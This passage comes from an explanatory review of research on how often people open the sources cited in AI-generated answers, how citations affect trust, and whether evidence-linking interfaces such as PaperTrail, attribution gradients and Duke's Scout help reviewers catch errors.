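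People probably overstate how often they click. They may remember the few times they opened a source and forget the many times they didn't, or they may give the answer that sounds responsible. The Reuters Institute warns about both problems. The Ipsos question was hypothetical, which makes it even easier to overstate. One of the eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed said she would click on a source, but probably not if she was in a rush.

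Differences between the groups may also explain some of the gap. People who ask a chatbot about the news may well be more curious about its sources than people who get an unrequested summary above their search results.

People who click a source may not be trying to check the answer. In the 2026 survey, 51 percent of chatbot users who clicked through said they wanted more detail. According to The Decoder, 44 percent wanted to verify facts and 43 percent wanted to check the source; people could give more than one reason. If that pattern holds for Google's summaries, fewer than half of the clicks in Pew's 1 percent were made to verify facts.

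### Readers rarely opened Wikipedia's references either

Readers rarely opened references even before AI wrote answers. *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia* (Piccardi, Redi and colleagues, 2020) covers a month of clicks on references in the English edition. Readers clicked a reference in 0.29 percent of page views overall, 0.56 percent on desktop computers and 0.13 percent on mobile devices.

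By this standard, 1 percent for AI summaries isn't low. The comparison is rough, because a long Wikipedia article may have hundreds of references that most visitors never reach, whereas Google shows a few sources beside a summary that is typically 67 words long. But most readers never had a habit of checking sources, so AI can't be blamed for destroying it.

Wikipedia's readers clicked on references more often in short articles and lower-quality articles. Piccardi and colleagues suggest that people turn to a reference when the article doesn't contain what they are looking for. That fits the chatbot survey, in which wanting more detail was the most common reason for clicking. If AI answers become more complete, people may open fewer sources even if the answers are no more accurate.

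### When it makes sense not to check

A low opening rate doesn't necessarily mean that people are careless. Many searches are trivial, and sometimes readers don't need to open a source because they only want a reminder of something they already know, such as an actor's name.

A check is worth making when

chance of finding an error × cost of acting on that error > cost of the check

Suppose a check takes two minutes and 11 percent of claims are unsupported, the lowest rate in the audits of Google's summaries. Then a claim is worth checking only if acting on an unsupported one would be worse than losing about 18 minutes (2 / 0.11). At the highest rate, 43 percent, the threshold falls to about five minutes. The real thresholds are higher because some unsupported claims are true. By this standard, it makes sense to check a drug dose but not a film date.

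This is a good argument against treating every unopened source as a failure, but it doesn't show that people open the right ones. The 1 percent is an average over all kinds of searches, and neither Pew nor Agarwal and Sen reported how often people opened cited sources when the stakes were high. In the Reuters Institute's survey, many people said they verify answers about health or politics, but self-reports like these overstate clicking in general.

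The students often agreed with an answer without looking at its references, and they were satisfied even with systems whose references were poor. People who decide what to check by how plausible it sounds will tend to miss plausible errors, which are the ones they most need sources to catch.

### From readers to reviewers

These rates shouldn't be applied directly to reviewers. A reader who skips a source mostly risks their own time or money, whereas a reviewer approves a text that other people will rely on. Reviewers also have some time set aside for the job, and many know the field. These differences should make them open more sources than people searching Google do.

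Reviewers also differ from other readers in ways that make them less likely to open a source. A reviewer may have a hundred citations to choose from, rather than the handful of links that a reader with one question gets. Familiarity with AI tools may not make people more likely to check, either. In the Ipsos study, about a quarter of people who used AI Mode once a month finished their search without leaving it, compared with almost 40 percent of daily users. Daily users may have become complacent, or they may just ask easier questions.

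Studies of reviewers also need a different unit of measurement, the share of important claims whose sources the reviewer opened. If a reviewer opens one source in a report with 50 citations, the opening rate is 100 percent when counted by document but 2 percent when counted by citation. Opening one source may be enough for a reader who wants one fact, but it leaves a reviewer with 49 unopened citations.

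## Do citations raise trust when nobody checks them?

People don't open most of the sources in AI answers, so a citation usually affects them only by being visible. Two randomised experiments found that visible citations raise trust a little. It is less certain that irrelevant citations raise trust as much as relevant ones.

### An experiment with irrelevant citations

In a one-day experiment in March 2024, Ding and colleagues had 303 people recruited online each ask ChatGPT-4 ten questions of their own choosing. ChatGPT-4 answered in at most three sentences, and participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see zero, one or five citations with every answer. They also randomly assigned those who saw citations to get either relevant or random ones.

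The software, not the model, chose all of these sources. After the model answered, the software sent the answer to Google and used the top results as the relevant citations. The random group got web addresses that the software had found for earlier participants' questions. Both groups saw only a number after the answer, and the address appeared when they moved the mouse over it.

| Citations per answer | Average trust (1–10) | People who hovered at least once |
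|---|---|---|
| None | 7.73 | – |
| One | 8.10 | 24 of 96 |
| Five | 8.17 | 59 of 101 |

Citations raised trust by about 0.4 points, and the difference between one citation and five could easily be due to chance. Ding and colleagues had expected five to work better, because people tend to trust what others seem to endorse. They suggest that one well-chosen citation may be enough, although most participants never checked the citations.

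People hovered over a citation in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one, or 9.8 percent. For the rest, they knew only that a source existed. That percentage overstates checking, because hovering showed only a web address. Five citation numerals are also easier to hover over by accident, which may partly explain why more people hovered in the group that saw five.

### Relevant and random citations

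Ding and colleagues also ran a regression that adjusts for age, education, politics and other characteristics. A relevant citation raised trust by 0.39 points, and trust was 0.27 points lower when the citation was random instead of relevant. Taken at face value, these estimates suggest that the mere presence of a citation accounts for about a third of the effect and its relevance for the rest.

Relevance probably didn't matter that much. The two kinds of citation looked identical until someone hovered over them, which happened for about one answer in ten. For hovering to lower the group's average by 0.27 points, each of those answers would have had to lose nearly three points. Answers with random citations that people hovered over averaged 7.55, only about 0.3 points below what the regression implies for the whole random group. Ding and colleagues also checked whether people who discovered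 an irrelevant source marked down later answers, and found no such drop.

The gap between relevant and random citations may be due to chance. The regression treats 3,040 ratings as independent, but they came from 303 people, some of whom probably gave high ratings throughout. If ratings by the same person had a correlation of 0.3, the true standard errors would be nearly twice the published ones. The gap would then not be statistically significant, and the overall effect of citations would be only barely significant.

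The same problem affects the abstract's claim that the increase in trust "held true even when the citations were random". In the regression, trust was only 0.13 points higher with random citations than with none, a difference that could be due to chance even using the published standard errors. The regression also implies a gain of less than 0.3 points for relevant and random citations combined, which doesn't fit well with the 0.4-point gain in the raw averages.

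So the experiment doesn't give a reliable figure for the effect of a placebo citation. But if citations did raise trust here, it must have been mostly through their appearance, because people usually had nothing else to judge by.

### Trust as anti-monitoring

Ding and colleagues drew two predictions from Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them. People should trust an answer more when they can check it, and those who do check should be the ones who trust it less. Their results matched both.

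The link between checking and low trust is only a correlation, though. The abstract reports a "significant decrease in trust when participants checked the citations", but nobody was assigned to check, so the study can't show that checking lowered trust. People may have hovered because they already doubted the answer, as the theory predicts. Or they may have hovered out of curiosity, seen an unconvincing address and lowered their rating. A difficult question could also have made people both more doubtful and more curious. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to require a random subset of participants to open the source before rating the answer.

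The test is also somewhat circular. If trusting an answer means not monitoring it, then hovering is itself a sign of distrust, and the correlation mainly shows that two measures of the same attitude agree.

### A larger experiment with broken links

Li and Aral (2025) recruited 4,927 US adults in March and April 2024 for *Human Trust in AI Search*. Everyone read Google's AI-written answers to the same nine questions, on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. One group of 785 saw the answers with clickable links, and another group of 814 saw the same text without links. The rest saw other designs. Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was, and the researchers combined these ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7.

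Links raised the trust score by 0.09 points, or about 0.08 standard deviations, roughly half the effect that Ding and colleagues found for relevant citations. People were also slightly more willing to share an answer with links. When Li and Aral randomly reshuffled the group assignments 500 times, a difference in trust this large appeared about 3 percent of the time, so the effect is probably real, but it is small. Highlighting uncertain statements in colour had a larger effect, lowering trust by 0.16 points.

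Links clearly raised people's trust in the answers to only three of the nine questions. One of those questions was about how governments fight inflation. Google's answer mistakenly included increasing government spending and cutting taxes, which are remedies for deflation, and it cited an article on "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation".

Li and Aral also tested bad links. For seven of the questions, they prepared a second version of the answer with one link replaced, using a dead link in five cases and a working link to an irrelevant page in two. People trusted the altered answers 0.02 points less, a difference that could easily be chance. Li and Aral conclude that references raise trust "even when they are hallucinated, invalid or broken".

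This conclusion is reasonable for an answer with one dead link among several. It is too strong for links to irrelevant pages, where the estimate is very imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.12, a range wider than the whole effect of having links. The experiment also didn't include answers in which every link was bad.

Some people in this study probably did open sources. Those who saw links spent about six seconds longer on each answer and made about one extra click for every three answers. The software counted all clicks on the page, including those on the rating questions, so nobody knows how many were on links. The extra effort was greatest on the first few answers, then faded. Even on the first answer, people given a bad link showed no sign of noticing, although the test could have missed a small drop in trust.

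People who trusted an answer more also clicked slightly more, which is the opposite of what the anti-monitoring theory predicts. The Reuters Institute's survey found the same pattern in people's self-reports. Neither result is strong evidence against the theory, since the first includes every kind of click and the second relies on memory. But they make it risky to treat a click as a sign of distrust. Some people click because they like the answer and want to read more.

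### Source icons that nobody could click

The experiment by Warren and colleagues comes closer to testing appearance alone. In June 2025 they showed 5,151 US adults who use AI one screenshot each of a chatbot conversation on a phone. The chatbot answered a question about snake plant care, a physics problem, or the dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug. Some people saw a correct answer and others a wrong one.

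The study also randomly varied what appeared with the answer. Some people saw source icons, some saw a confidence rating (as a label, a percentage or a chat bubble), and some saw source icons along with a sentence that expressed high or low confidence. A control group saw only the answer.

Before participants learned whether the answer was right, those who saw source icons trusted the chatbot slightly more (by 0.16 standard deviations) than those who saw a confidence percentage. They also had a slightly better overall impression of it than people who saw percentages or bubbles. But their trust did not differ significantly from that of people who saw no indicator.

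This doesn't contradict Li and Aral. The published statistics imply that only about 1,040 of the 5,151 people were in the two relevant groups, which saw either source icons alone or no indicator. That is too few to reliably detect an effect of 0.08 standard deviations.

The researchers then told participants whether the chatbot had been right, and the differences in trust between the displays disappeared. Trust depended almost entirely on correctness, with a gap of 1.9 standard deviations between right and wrong answers. This is unsurprising, because people who know an answer is wrong don't need the icons under it to judge it. In ordinary use nobody reveals the correct answer, so the ratings from before this step matter more.

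Those earlier ratings show how poorly people could judge the answers from the text. On a five-point accuracy scale, they rated correct answers 3.78 and wrong answers 3.63. One wrong answer recommended watering a snake plant every day, and another gave a starting dose of labetalol that was five times too high. Answers with source icons scored 3.79, compared with 3.66 for answers with a confidence percentage. That difference was almost as large as the one between correct and wrong answers, but it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

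Participants saw static screenshots, so they couldn't open the sources, and their judgements had no consequences. Warren and colleagues suggest that people may therefore have had less reason to pay attention to the indicators. Each person also saw only one answer, so the experiment can't show what happens after months of seeing citations that usually look fine.

### Citations as a quick sign of truth

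One of the eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed said that a link "makes it seem like they actually went in and did research". This person treated the link as evidence that the checking had already happened.

Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, observed the same attitude in practice. They asked 20 students to think aloud while using Microsoft's Copilot to look up the health effects of a cooking ingredient and plan a day out. The students knew that AI systems make things up, and said they would check anything with real consequences. But when they saw a citation, they usually felt no need to look further, especially if the answer seemed plausible.

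One student asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme. The answer cited a website with an address ending in .org.uk, which the student assumed was reliable because it seemed to belong to an NHS trust. The interviewer then asked what the website was about. It offered training in how to talk to people in distress, and its address happened to contain the words "sage and thyme". The student still thought the answer was correct because it sounded logical, but now had some doubts.

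Seymour and colleagues argue that citations may never solve the problem of inaccurate answers, because a model that can get an answer wrong can get its citation wrong in the same way. That seems too pessimistic. The incorrect thyme citation gave the student a reason to doubt the answer as soon as they looked at the citation properly, but they needed a prompt to look.

The researchers suspect that the students trusted citations because they expect them to be accurate in academic writing. That expectation is somewhat too high, since about one in six quotations in medical papers contains an error. The participants were mostly young women at one university, so we can't tell from this study how common this attitude is. Still, it is a plausible explanation for the small increases in trust in the experiments.

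### When the extra trust is warranted

If answers with citations are more accurate on average, it still makes sense to trust them more without opening the sources, much as a patient trusts a doctor's licence without phoning the medical board. In the experiments by Ding and colleagues and by Li and Aral, citations couldn't have made the answers more accurate, because the researchers added or removed them after the model had written the text. But participants may have been applying a rule that works well elsewhere.

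*Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) offers some support for this view. The study showed 21 crowd workers pairs of AI answers, one better than the other, and asked which they trusted more. The workers chose the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons. When they saw the same pairs again with truthful information about the answers' sources or gaps in coverage, they chose it in 165. Sources seemed to matter most for factual questions, and some workers said they didn't care about them for questions of opinion.

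However, sources were an unusually good guide to which answer was better in this test. In the comparisons about sources, the better answer had supporting passages and the worse one had a notice that its origin couldn't be traced. Someone who preferred any answer with sources would have been right every time. In commercial systems, unsupported claims often have citations too. The sample was also narrower than it looks, since six of the workers supplied 180 of the 300 judgements.

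The best evidence gives no sign that cited answers are more accurate. In the audit of Google's health Overviews by Agnoli and colleagues, those with citations earned 39.2 percent of the points available under physicians' criteria, and those without earned 40.4 percent. This isn't a fair comparison, because Google left out sources more often when the question was long or risky. Sources were missing for 17.6 percent of high-risk questions and 6.4 percent of low-risk ones.

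Looking at who published the source may help slightly. In the same audit, answers scored a little higher when the cited pages had a credentialed author or came from a public or academic institution, among other signs of quality, but the correlation was only 0.10. Experts in another study couldn't judge a source's trustworthiness from the quality of the answer. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) covers a public service built to answer questions about the EU before a national referendum. The experts objected to at least one source in over a third of the answers they reviewed, which the service had based on open web searches.

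To tell whether the extra trust is warranted, researchers would need to compare it with the actual difference in accuracy between cited and uncited answers. They could put the same questions to systems that do and don't cite sources and have experts grade the answers. Suppose that 80 percent of the uncited answers and 85 percent of the cited ones were correct. People who saw a citation would then be justified in being about five percentage points more confident that an answer was correct. If they were 15 points more confident, they would be trusting citations too much.

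Researchers would also need to show people correct and incorrect answers with relevant citations, placebo citations or none, and ask how likely each answer was to be correct. If citations raised these estimates equally for correct and incorrect answers, the citations would make people more trusting but no better at telling the two apart. Warren and colleagues tested correct and incorrect answers, but they asked people to rate their trust on a five-point scale, which can't be compared directly with an accuracy rate.

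## Does linking each claim to its exact evidence change what reviewers do?

Reviewers in Fang and colleagues' survey most often asked for a tool that finds the exact supporting passage. Several teams have built and tested such tools. The tools got people to look at more evidence when that was their assigned task, and sometimes improved what they wrote. But in the study closest to a reviewer's job, people trusted the AI model less and still kept about as much of its text.

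### How PaperTrail matches claims to evidence

That study tested PaperTrail, which Martin-Boyle and colleagues built for researchers who ask an AI model questions about a set of scientific papers. It works in three stages.

1. Before anyone asks a question, a language model goes through each paper paragraph by paragraph and lists its claims. For each claim, the software stores sentences from the paper with a similar meaning as possible evidence.
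2. When a user asks a question, one model writes an answer and another splits the answer into separate claims.
3. The software selects the claims in the papers that are most relevant to the question, and a model pairs them with equivalent claims in the answer.

Clicking a claim in the answer brings up the matching claim from a paper, along with its evidence. Red cards show relevant claims that the answer left out, which ordinary citations can't do, and a bar shows how much of the relevant material the answer covers.

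The first step, extracting claims, works fairly well. On a set of biomedical abstracts, the method found 88 percent of the claims that human annotators had marked. Only 63 percent of the claims it extracted matched one of theirs, but most of the others were also valid. The test didn't cover how well the method pairs claims in an answer with claims in papers, which users also depend on.

### Twenty-six researchers at NASA

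NASA scientists and engineers worked with four papers about Mars exploration that they didn't already know well. In one task, they edited a 300-word AI-written draft comparing the papers, and in the other, an AI-written defence of one paper against likely criticism. Each person used PaperTrail for one task and a comparison interface for the other, and was told to aim for about 20 minutes per task.

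The comparison interface already had fairly precise links. Clicking a highlighted sentence in an answer showed the source passage word for word. The study therefore compares fine links with somewhat coarser ones, and can't show what either does compared with no links.

| Average | Sentence links | PaperTrail | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1–7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | 0.015 |
| Reliance on the draft (0–1) | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
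| Confidence in own work (1–7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | 0.53 |
| Usability rating | 5.05 | 4.48 | 0.026 |
| Clicks on source features | 8.3 | 12.5 | 0.14 |

(The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two interfaces had the same effect.)

The drop in trust is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The published statistics imply a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.1 to 1.0 points. The cause is less clear. Seeing what an answer had left out may have made people more sceptical, as the designers intended. But some of the lost trust may just be irritation, because people also found PaperTrail harder to use. With both interfaces, people who gave low usability ratings tended to give low trust ratings too. Answering and annotating a new question took about 90 seconds, and one participant called the response times "excruciatingly slow".

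Martin-Boyle and colleagues call the difference in clicks "marginally significant", but a p-value of 0.14 doesn't meet any usual standard for significance. PaperTrail also gave people more things to click on.

### What the reliance score measures

The study measured reliance by how little people changed the draft:

reliance = 1 − (words changed / words in the longer version)

"Words changed" is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the draft into the edited text. The software first removes common words such as "the" and treats forms like "support" and "supports" as the same word.

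Suppose a draft consists of the sentence "The base will support 50 people", and a reviewer finds that the source gives 36. Four words count (base, support, 50, people) and one has changed, so reliance is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. If the same sentence is part of a 300-word draft in which about 180 words count, the same correction gives 1 − 1/180, or about 0.994. A reviewer who found and fixed the draft's only serious error would therefore seem to have relied on it almost completely, while someone who rewrote half of it for style without opening a source would seem far more independent.

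One participant reported making no edits, but had asked the system questions to verify its answers. That person would get a reliance score of 1, as would someone who submitted the draft unread. Martin-Boyle and colleagues acknowledge that the measure mixes different behaviours. They also didn't grade the edited texts, so we don't know whether people using PaperTrail removed more unsupported claims.

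Even as a measure of editing, the result doesn't rule out a useful effect. If each person's two scores had a correlation of 0.5, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference would run from about −0.08 to 0.13. At −0.08, people using PaperTrail would have changed an extra 8 percent of the text, enough to correct several errors.

The researchers also excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished the study, because these participants had rushed through without using the interface, typed gibberish, or said that slow responses had kept them from engaging. Those exclusions make sense for testing whether a tool helps the people who use it, but a test of whether reviewers will check should count people who ignore the evidence panel.

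More than half of the participants mentioned time pressure. One said the short time made them depend on the AI more and check less. Another wrote, "I did not have to actually read any of the papers."

There is one hint that PaperTrail changed how people made decisions. With sentence links, people who trusted the model more edited less (a correlation of 0.57), but with PaperTrail the correlation was only 0.06. Perhaps people using PaperTrail relied on the evidence for particular claims instead of their general opinion of the model. But the difference between the correlations is only borderline significant, and the researchers calculated dozens of correlations.

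### Previews can replace opening the source

*Seeing to Think* (He and Liu, 2026) tested how the display of sources affects what people do with them. In the study, 372 US adults questioned an AI search system and wrote a short essay on a policy issue, such as universal health care. Each had to ask at least four questions and cite at least four sources.

Each source had a card with its title, website and a short extract. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four displays, which hid the cards in a collapsible list, showed them when the user hovered over a citation, listed them below each answer, or placed them in a sidebar next to the citations.

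| Display | Hovers over cards | Times a source was opened | Total reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsible list | 5.5 | 4.5 | 69 seconds |
| Hover card | 6.2 | 1.2 | 23 seconds |
| Footer | 26.0 | 2.2 | 41 seconds |
| Sidebar | 33.1 | 2.6 | 52 seconds |

(Figures are averages per person for the whole session.)

The answers contained about 26 citations per person. People using hover cards put an average of 5.4 citations in their essays but opened sources only 1.2 times on average, so they can't have opened most of the sources they cited.

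He and Liu describe the rate of opening full texts as low and uniform across the displays. The rate was low, but in their own figures people with the collapsible list opened sources almost four times as often as those with hover cards, probably because a preview answers some of the questions that would otherwise make people click. That saves time if the extract contains the supporting passage. If it only shows that the page is about the right subject, people may stop checking too early.

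The sidebar had no clear effect on trust. A language model graded people's essays for critical thinking. The estimates suggest that the sidebar lowered scores when people saw few citations and raised them when people saw more than about 18. But people who asked more questions saw more citations, so the number wasn't randomly assigned and this finding needs a separate test.

A much smaller study, *Will Gen Z users look for evidence to verify QA System-generated answers?* (Gayen, Demner-Fushman and Gupta, 2025), looked at whether people use links after each sentence more than links at the end of an answer. Eight summer interns worked through eight health questions, each with a different page layout. They read each answer, explored its evidence if they wanted to, and then chose what to do. Only three interns consistently clicked the links.

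According to the published tables, participants clicked links 46 times in the four layouts with links after each sentence and 63 times in the four with links at the end. One person made 67 of these 109 clicks, so the comparison means little, but it gives no sign that sentence-level links encouraged checking. Only three people followed the links, the same three who said they didn't trust the answers. Gayen and colleagues report that these three made better health decisions, although with so few people this could easily be a coincidence.

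### Unfolding a citation in steps

Attribution gradients are a more elaborate design that reveals the evidence behind a citation in steps. *Attribution Gradients* (Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers scientific questions and has this design built in. When a user clicks a cited sentence, the system splits it into separate claims. The user can select a claim to see how many passages support or contradict it, then read those passages or open the paper with the relevant text highlighted.

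Some passages cite another paper instead of presenting evidence. Reviewers can often expand the citation to see extracts from that paper. This helps them check second-hand claims, like the ones in articles that misused the 1980 opioid letter, without having to track down the original source.

Fifteen students with experience with academic papers tried the design. In one ten-minute task, they used it to review the evidence for a single claim, as if preparing to explain the claim to a colleague. In another, they used a chatbot loaded with the same papers. After each task, they rewrote the claim from memory to match the evidence.

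A grader who didn't know which tool people had used gave the revised claims an average score of 4.00 with attribution gradients and 2.87 with the chatbot. For factual correctness, the averages were 4.13 and 3.07. Both differences were large and remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

People also looked at far more evidence. With attribution gradients, they opened a passage in its source a median of 20 times, while with the chatbot they opened a median of two papers. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because several of the 20 passages may have come from one paper. Twenty openings in ten minutes also leaves at most 30 seconds for each on average. Still, the better revisions suggest that people took in what they saw. Twelve of the 15 also expanded at least one citation to see the paper behind it.

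They also remembered more of the evidence, scoring 51 percent on a recall test compared with 17 percent after using the chatbot. The comparison was unfair, though, because the researchers chose the test questions from evidence displayed by their own tool.

The researchers describe their prototype as an upper bound on the design's usefulness. They prepared the evidence in advance, partly by hand, because the software was too slow for live use. The software also made mistakes. A judge's labels matched the software's for 73.5 percent of the supporting passages, and most of the rest were relevant to the claim but lacked specific evidence for it. Reviewers would still have to read the passages rather than rely on the counts.

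### Phrase-level links in medical summaries

The largest improvement came from a study with much shorter texts. *Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024) placed AI-written summaries next to the medical notes they summarised. Hovering over a phrase in the summary highlighted the matching words in the note. For example, hovering over "an abnormal heart sound" highlighted the doctor's technical description of a murmur.

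Most of the participants came from a patient and family advisory council. Twenty people each answered four questions, two with links and two without, about summaries containing real errors made by GPT-4. They answered 28 of 40 questions correctly with links (70 percent) and 5 of 40 without (12.5 percent). They took 1.8 minutes per question with links and 2.9 without. When the summaries contained no errors, the links made a smaller difference (90 percent correct compared with 75), which could be due to chance.

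Without links, people had to search the note themselves and usually got the answer wrong, but they reported about the same confidence as with links.

The experiment shows that phrase-level links can make it much easier to compare a summary with its note for someone already trying to do so. It provides little evidence about whether people would choose to compare them, because the questions required participants to notice and resolve disagreements between the two, and a typical note was only about 300 words long.

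Links can also mislead reviewers. When clinicians reviewed 159 links, they found 129 completely correct, 18 with slight differences in meaning and 12 incorrect. The researchers warn that a wrong link could make readers overestimate how well the note supports a claim. Thorough checking was slow even for experts, who typically took 10 to 25 minutes to validate one summary of about 150 words and its links.

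### Source links in hospital software

Hospitals have started using similar links, so researchers should be able to see what professionals do with them in ordinary work. So far, researchers have mostly reported whether clinicians like the software and how often they use it.

In *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026) tested summaries in which clicking any sentence opens the patient's record at the matching line. The 46 clinicians and medical students who tried the interface on invented patient records gave it an average usability score of 86 out of 100. One said that seeing the exact line "makes it much easier to trust the summary". The study didn't measure whether anyone noticed errors. At least one author is affiliated with Abstractive Health, which sells this kind of software.

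The software links each claim to the most similar sentence in the original note, and classes the match as verified if the similarity score is at least 0.70. But a sentence can be similar to a claim without supporting it, since two sentences that give different doses of the same drug can be almost identical.

Doctors' enthusiasm is also a poor predictor of measurable benefits. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, 87.5 percent of physicians said that summaries of patient records would make them faster, but the summaries didn't significantly reduce the time they took to answer questions about a record. Some ignored the summaries altogether after noticing what seemed to be small mistakes.

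The largest deployment is Scout, which Duke University's health system made widely available to its doctors and other practitioners in July 2026. Scout answers questions about a patient's record and attaches citations to every claim. Selecting a citation opens an "evidence card" with the original note or test result. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 2,635 people used Scout for 80,465 tasks in 11 months.

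The main results cover who used Scout, what they asked for and what it cost, but not how often anyone opened an evidence card. This gap matters because Duke's safeguards depend partly on clinicians checking answers. When clinicians save a prompt for their own use, Duke requires no further evaluation of it but expects them to validate each answer.

Reviewers who open the card may still miss an error. Before deployment, clinicians testing a task for writing discharge summaries noticed that the model sometimes misread descriptions of drug doses and added them up incorrectly. Yeh and colleagues note that the results looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew how clinicians record doses could spot the mistake. A reviewer without that knowledge could have opened the source with one click, read it, and still approved the wrong dose. Duke changed the software so that it copies medication information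 word for word and doesn't calculate doses.

### Which effects recur

| Study | Looking at evidence | Trust or confidence | What people produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperTrail | No clear difference in clicks | Lower trust in the model | No clear difference in amount of editing |
| *Seeing to Think* | More previews or more openings, depending on the display | No clear difference in trust | Mixed effects on essay scores |
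| Gayen and colleagues | Few people clicked with any layout | No comparison between layouts | No clear difference in decisions |
| *Attribution Gradients* | Many more passages opened | No direct comparison of trust | More accurate revised claims |
| *Traceable Text* | No count of links used | No clear difference in confidence | More correct answers when summaries had errors |

The effect on trust is the least consistent. PaperTrail lowered it, while some clinicians who used sentence-level links said they trusted the summary more. Both reactions could be sensible, since trust should depend on what the links reveal. PaperTrail showed what the model had omitted, while the clinicians saw each sentence lead to a matching line.

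Design affects how much people look at evidence, but it can shift their attention from the full source to a preview as easily as it can lead them to the source. The two studies that found improvements in people's work graded accuracy and gave people a narrow task. PaperTrail's study did neither, so its null result on editing doesn't contradict them.

Time may explain much of the difference. In the attribution gradients study, people had ten minutes for one claim. If PaperTrail's 300-word drafts contained about 15 claims each, its users had little more than a minute per claim, including time spent editing and waiting for answers. A reviewer who spent three hours just checking a hundred citations would have less than two minutes for each.

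## When people do check, do they catch the errors?

In the best experiment on this question, links made people better at rejecting wrong AI answers, but people who opened a link still ended up with the wrong answer more than half the time. Reviewers who carefully compare a claim with its cited passage can also miss some errors, because the two match and the problem lies elsewhere.

### The strongest evidence in favour of sources

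In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 US adults answer eight factual questions with help from an invented AI system called Theta. Each question had two possible answers. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had got right, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil.

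Each participant saw four right answers and four wrong ones from Theta. Half of the answers came with three clickable links and half with a paragraph of explanation, in every combination, so some had both and some had neither. Participants could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search the web themselves.

| What came with Theta's answer | People's accuracy when Theta was right | People's accuracy when Theta was wrong | Average |
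|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% |
| Links | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often whether it was right or wrong. Links made them agree more often when it was right and less often when it was wrong, as an aid to checking should. Links reduced overreliance, meaning agreement with wrong answers, from 78.2 to 68.2 percent when Theta gave only an answer, and from 82.8 to 76.9 percent when it also gave an explanation. Overreliance would have risen if links had only reassured people.

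The second drop matters more in practice, because AI answers normally include an explanation. By a rough calculation, that drop alone could be due to chance, but the researchers did not find that explanations significantly changed the effect of links.

When Theta gave a bare wrong answer, links raised people's average confidence in their own final answer from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7, although most people were wrong with or without them.

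The conditions were also unusually good for checking. The linked pages were real and relevant, and they tended to be accurate even when Theta's answer was wrong, so opening one would often have exposed the error. Kim and colleagues warn that junk sources or broken links might make overreliance worse.

Theta was also wrong half the time. If it had been right 90 percent of the time and people had behaved the same way, adding links to explained answers would have raised people's accuracy only from 72.1 to 74.2 percent.

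### What people gained by clicking

The comparison between answers with and without links shows the effect of having sources available. Most of the 308 participants (189) never clicked a link, and 45 clicked at least one every time they had the chance.

When Theta was wrong, people answered correctly 37.0 percent of the time when they clicked a link, 24.2 percent when they had links but didn't click, and 19.5 percent when they had no links. So even when they clicked, they were wrong 63 percent of the time. We don't know whether they missed the relevant passage, misread it, or found it and believed Theta anyway.

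Links improved accuracy on Theta's wrong answers by about eight percentage points overall. If the people who clicked would otherwise have got 19.5 percent right, their improvement accounts for a little over half of that, and the rest came from people who didn't click. Those people may have learned something from the web addresses, or the difference may be due to chance.

People were also no better at choosing which answers to check. They clicked about as often when Theta was right as when it was wrong.

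In a smaller study by the same team, 16 people asked ChatGPT questions while thinking aloud. When ChatGPT's answer was wrong and they checked its sources, they reached the right answer seven times but still agreed with ChatGPT four times. One person had accepted an answer about the number of grains of rice on a Go board, then learned from the sources that ChatGPT had the board size wrong.

Errors that people could see without clicking had at least as large an effect. Three of Theta's 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One answered "yes" to the question about Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million. People agreed with 69.7 percent of the contradictory wrong answers and 83.3 percent of the consistent ones. This comparison is rougher than the one for links because the contradictions occurred on particular questions, not at random.

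### Checking against the open web

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) let 199 people check a chatbot's answers however they liked. They gave people six multiple-choice questions, three of which the chatbot answered wrongly. Its answers included working links, and a button opened a web search. A browser extension recorded the pages people visited.

For all six questions, 82 people visited ordinary web pages (as opposed to other AI tools) to check the chatbot's answer, while 63 people did so for none of them. Almost nobody used the attached sources, which made up only 1 percent of the ordinary pages people visited.

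Whether people looked elsewhere depended mostly on the person. Those who generally trusted chatbots were much less likely to look elsewhere, and people didn't do it more often when the chatbot was wrong.

Visiting more web pages did not measurably improve people's accuracy, whether the chatbot was right or wrong. They still relied heavily on the chatbot, and their odds of answering correctly were about eight times as high when it was right.

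This doesn't show that checking against the web is useless, because Yazan and colleagues deliberately gave the chatbot the most common misleading answer from search results. For example, the chatbot named French Guiana as the country with the most forest per person. French Guiana does have the most, but it is a French territory, not a country. Someone who searched could easily find a page that seemed to confirm the answer.

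The analysis may also have understated the benefit of searching. It adjusted for how difficult people thought each question was for the chatbot, but people gave that rating after answering. Someone who searched and found a mistake would naturally rate the question as difficult, so the adjustment could remove part of the effect.

The two experiments are therefore compatible. Checking seems to help much more when the pages people open contradict the wrong answer than when they repeat it.

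### Why people who choose to check are a poor guide

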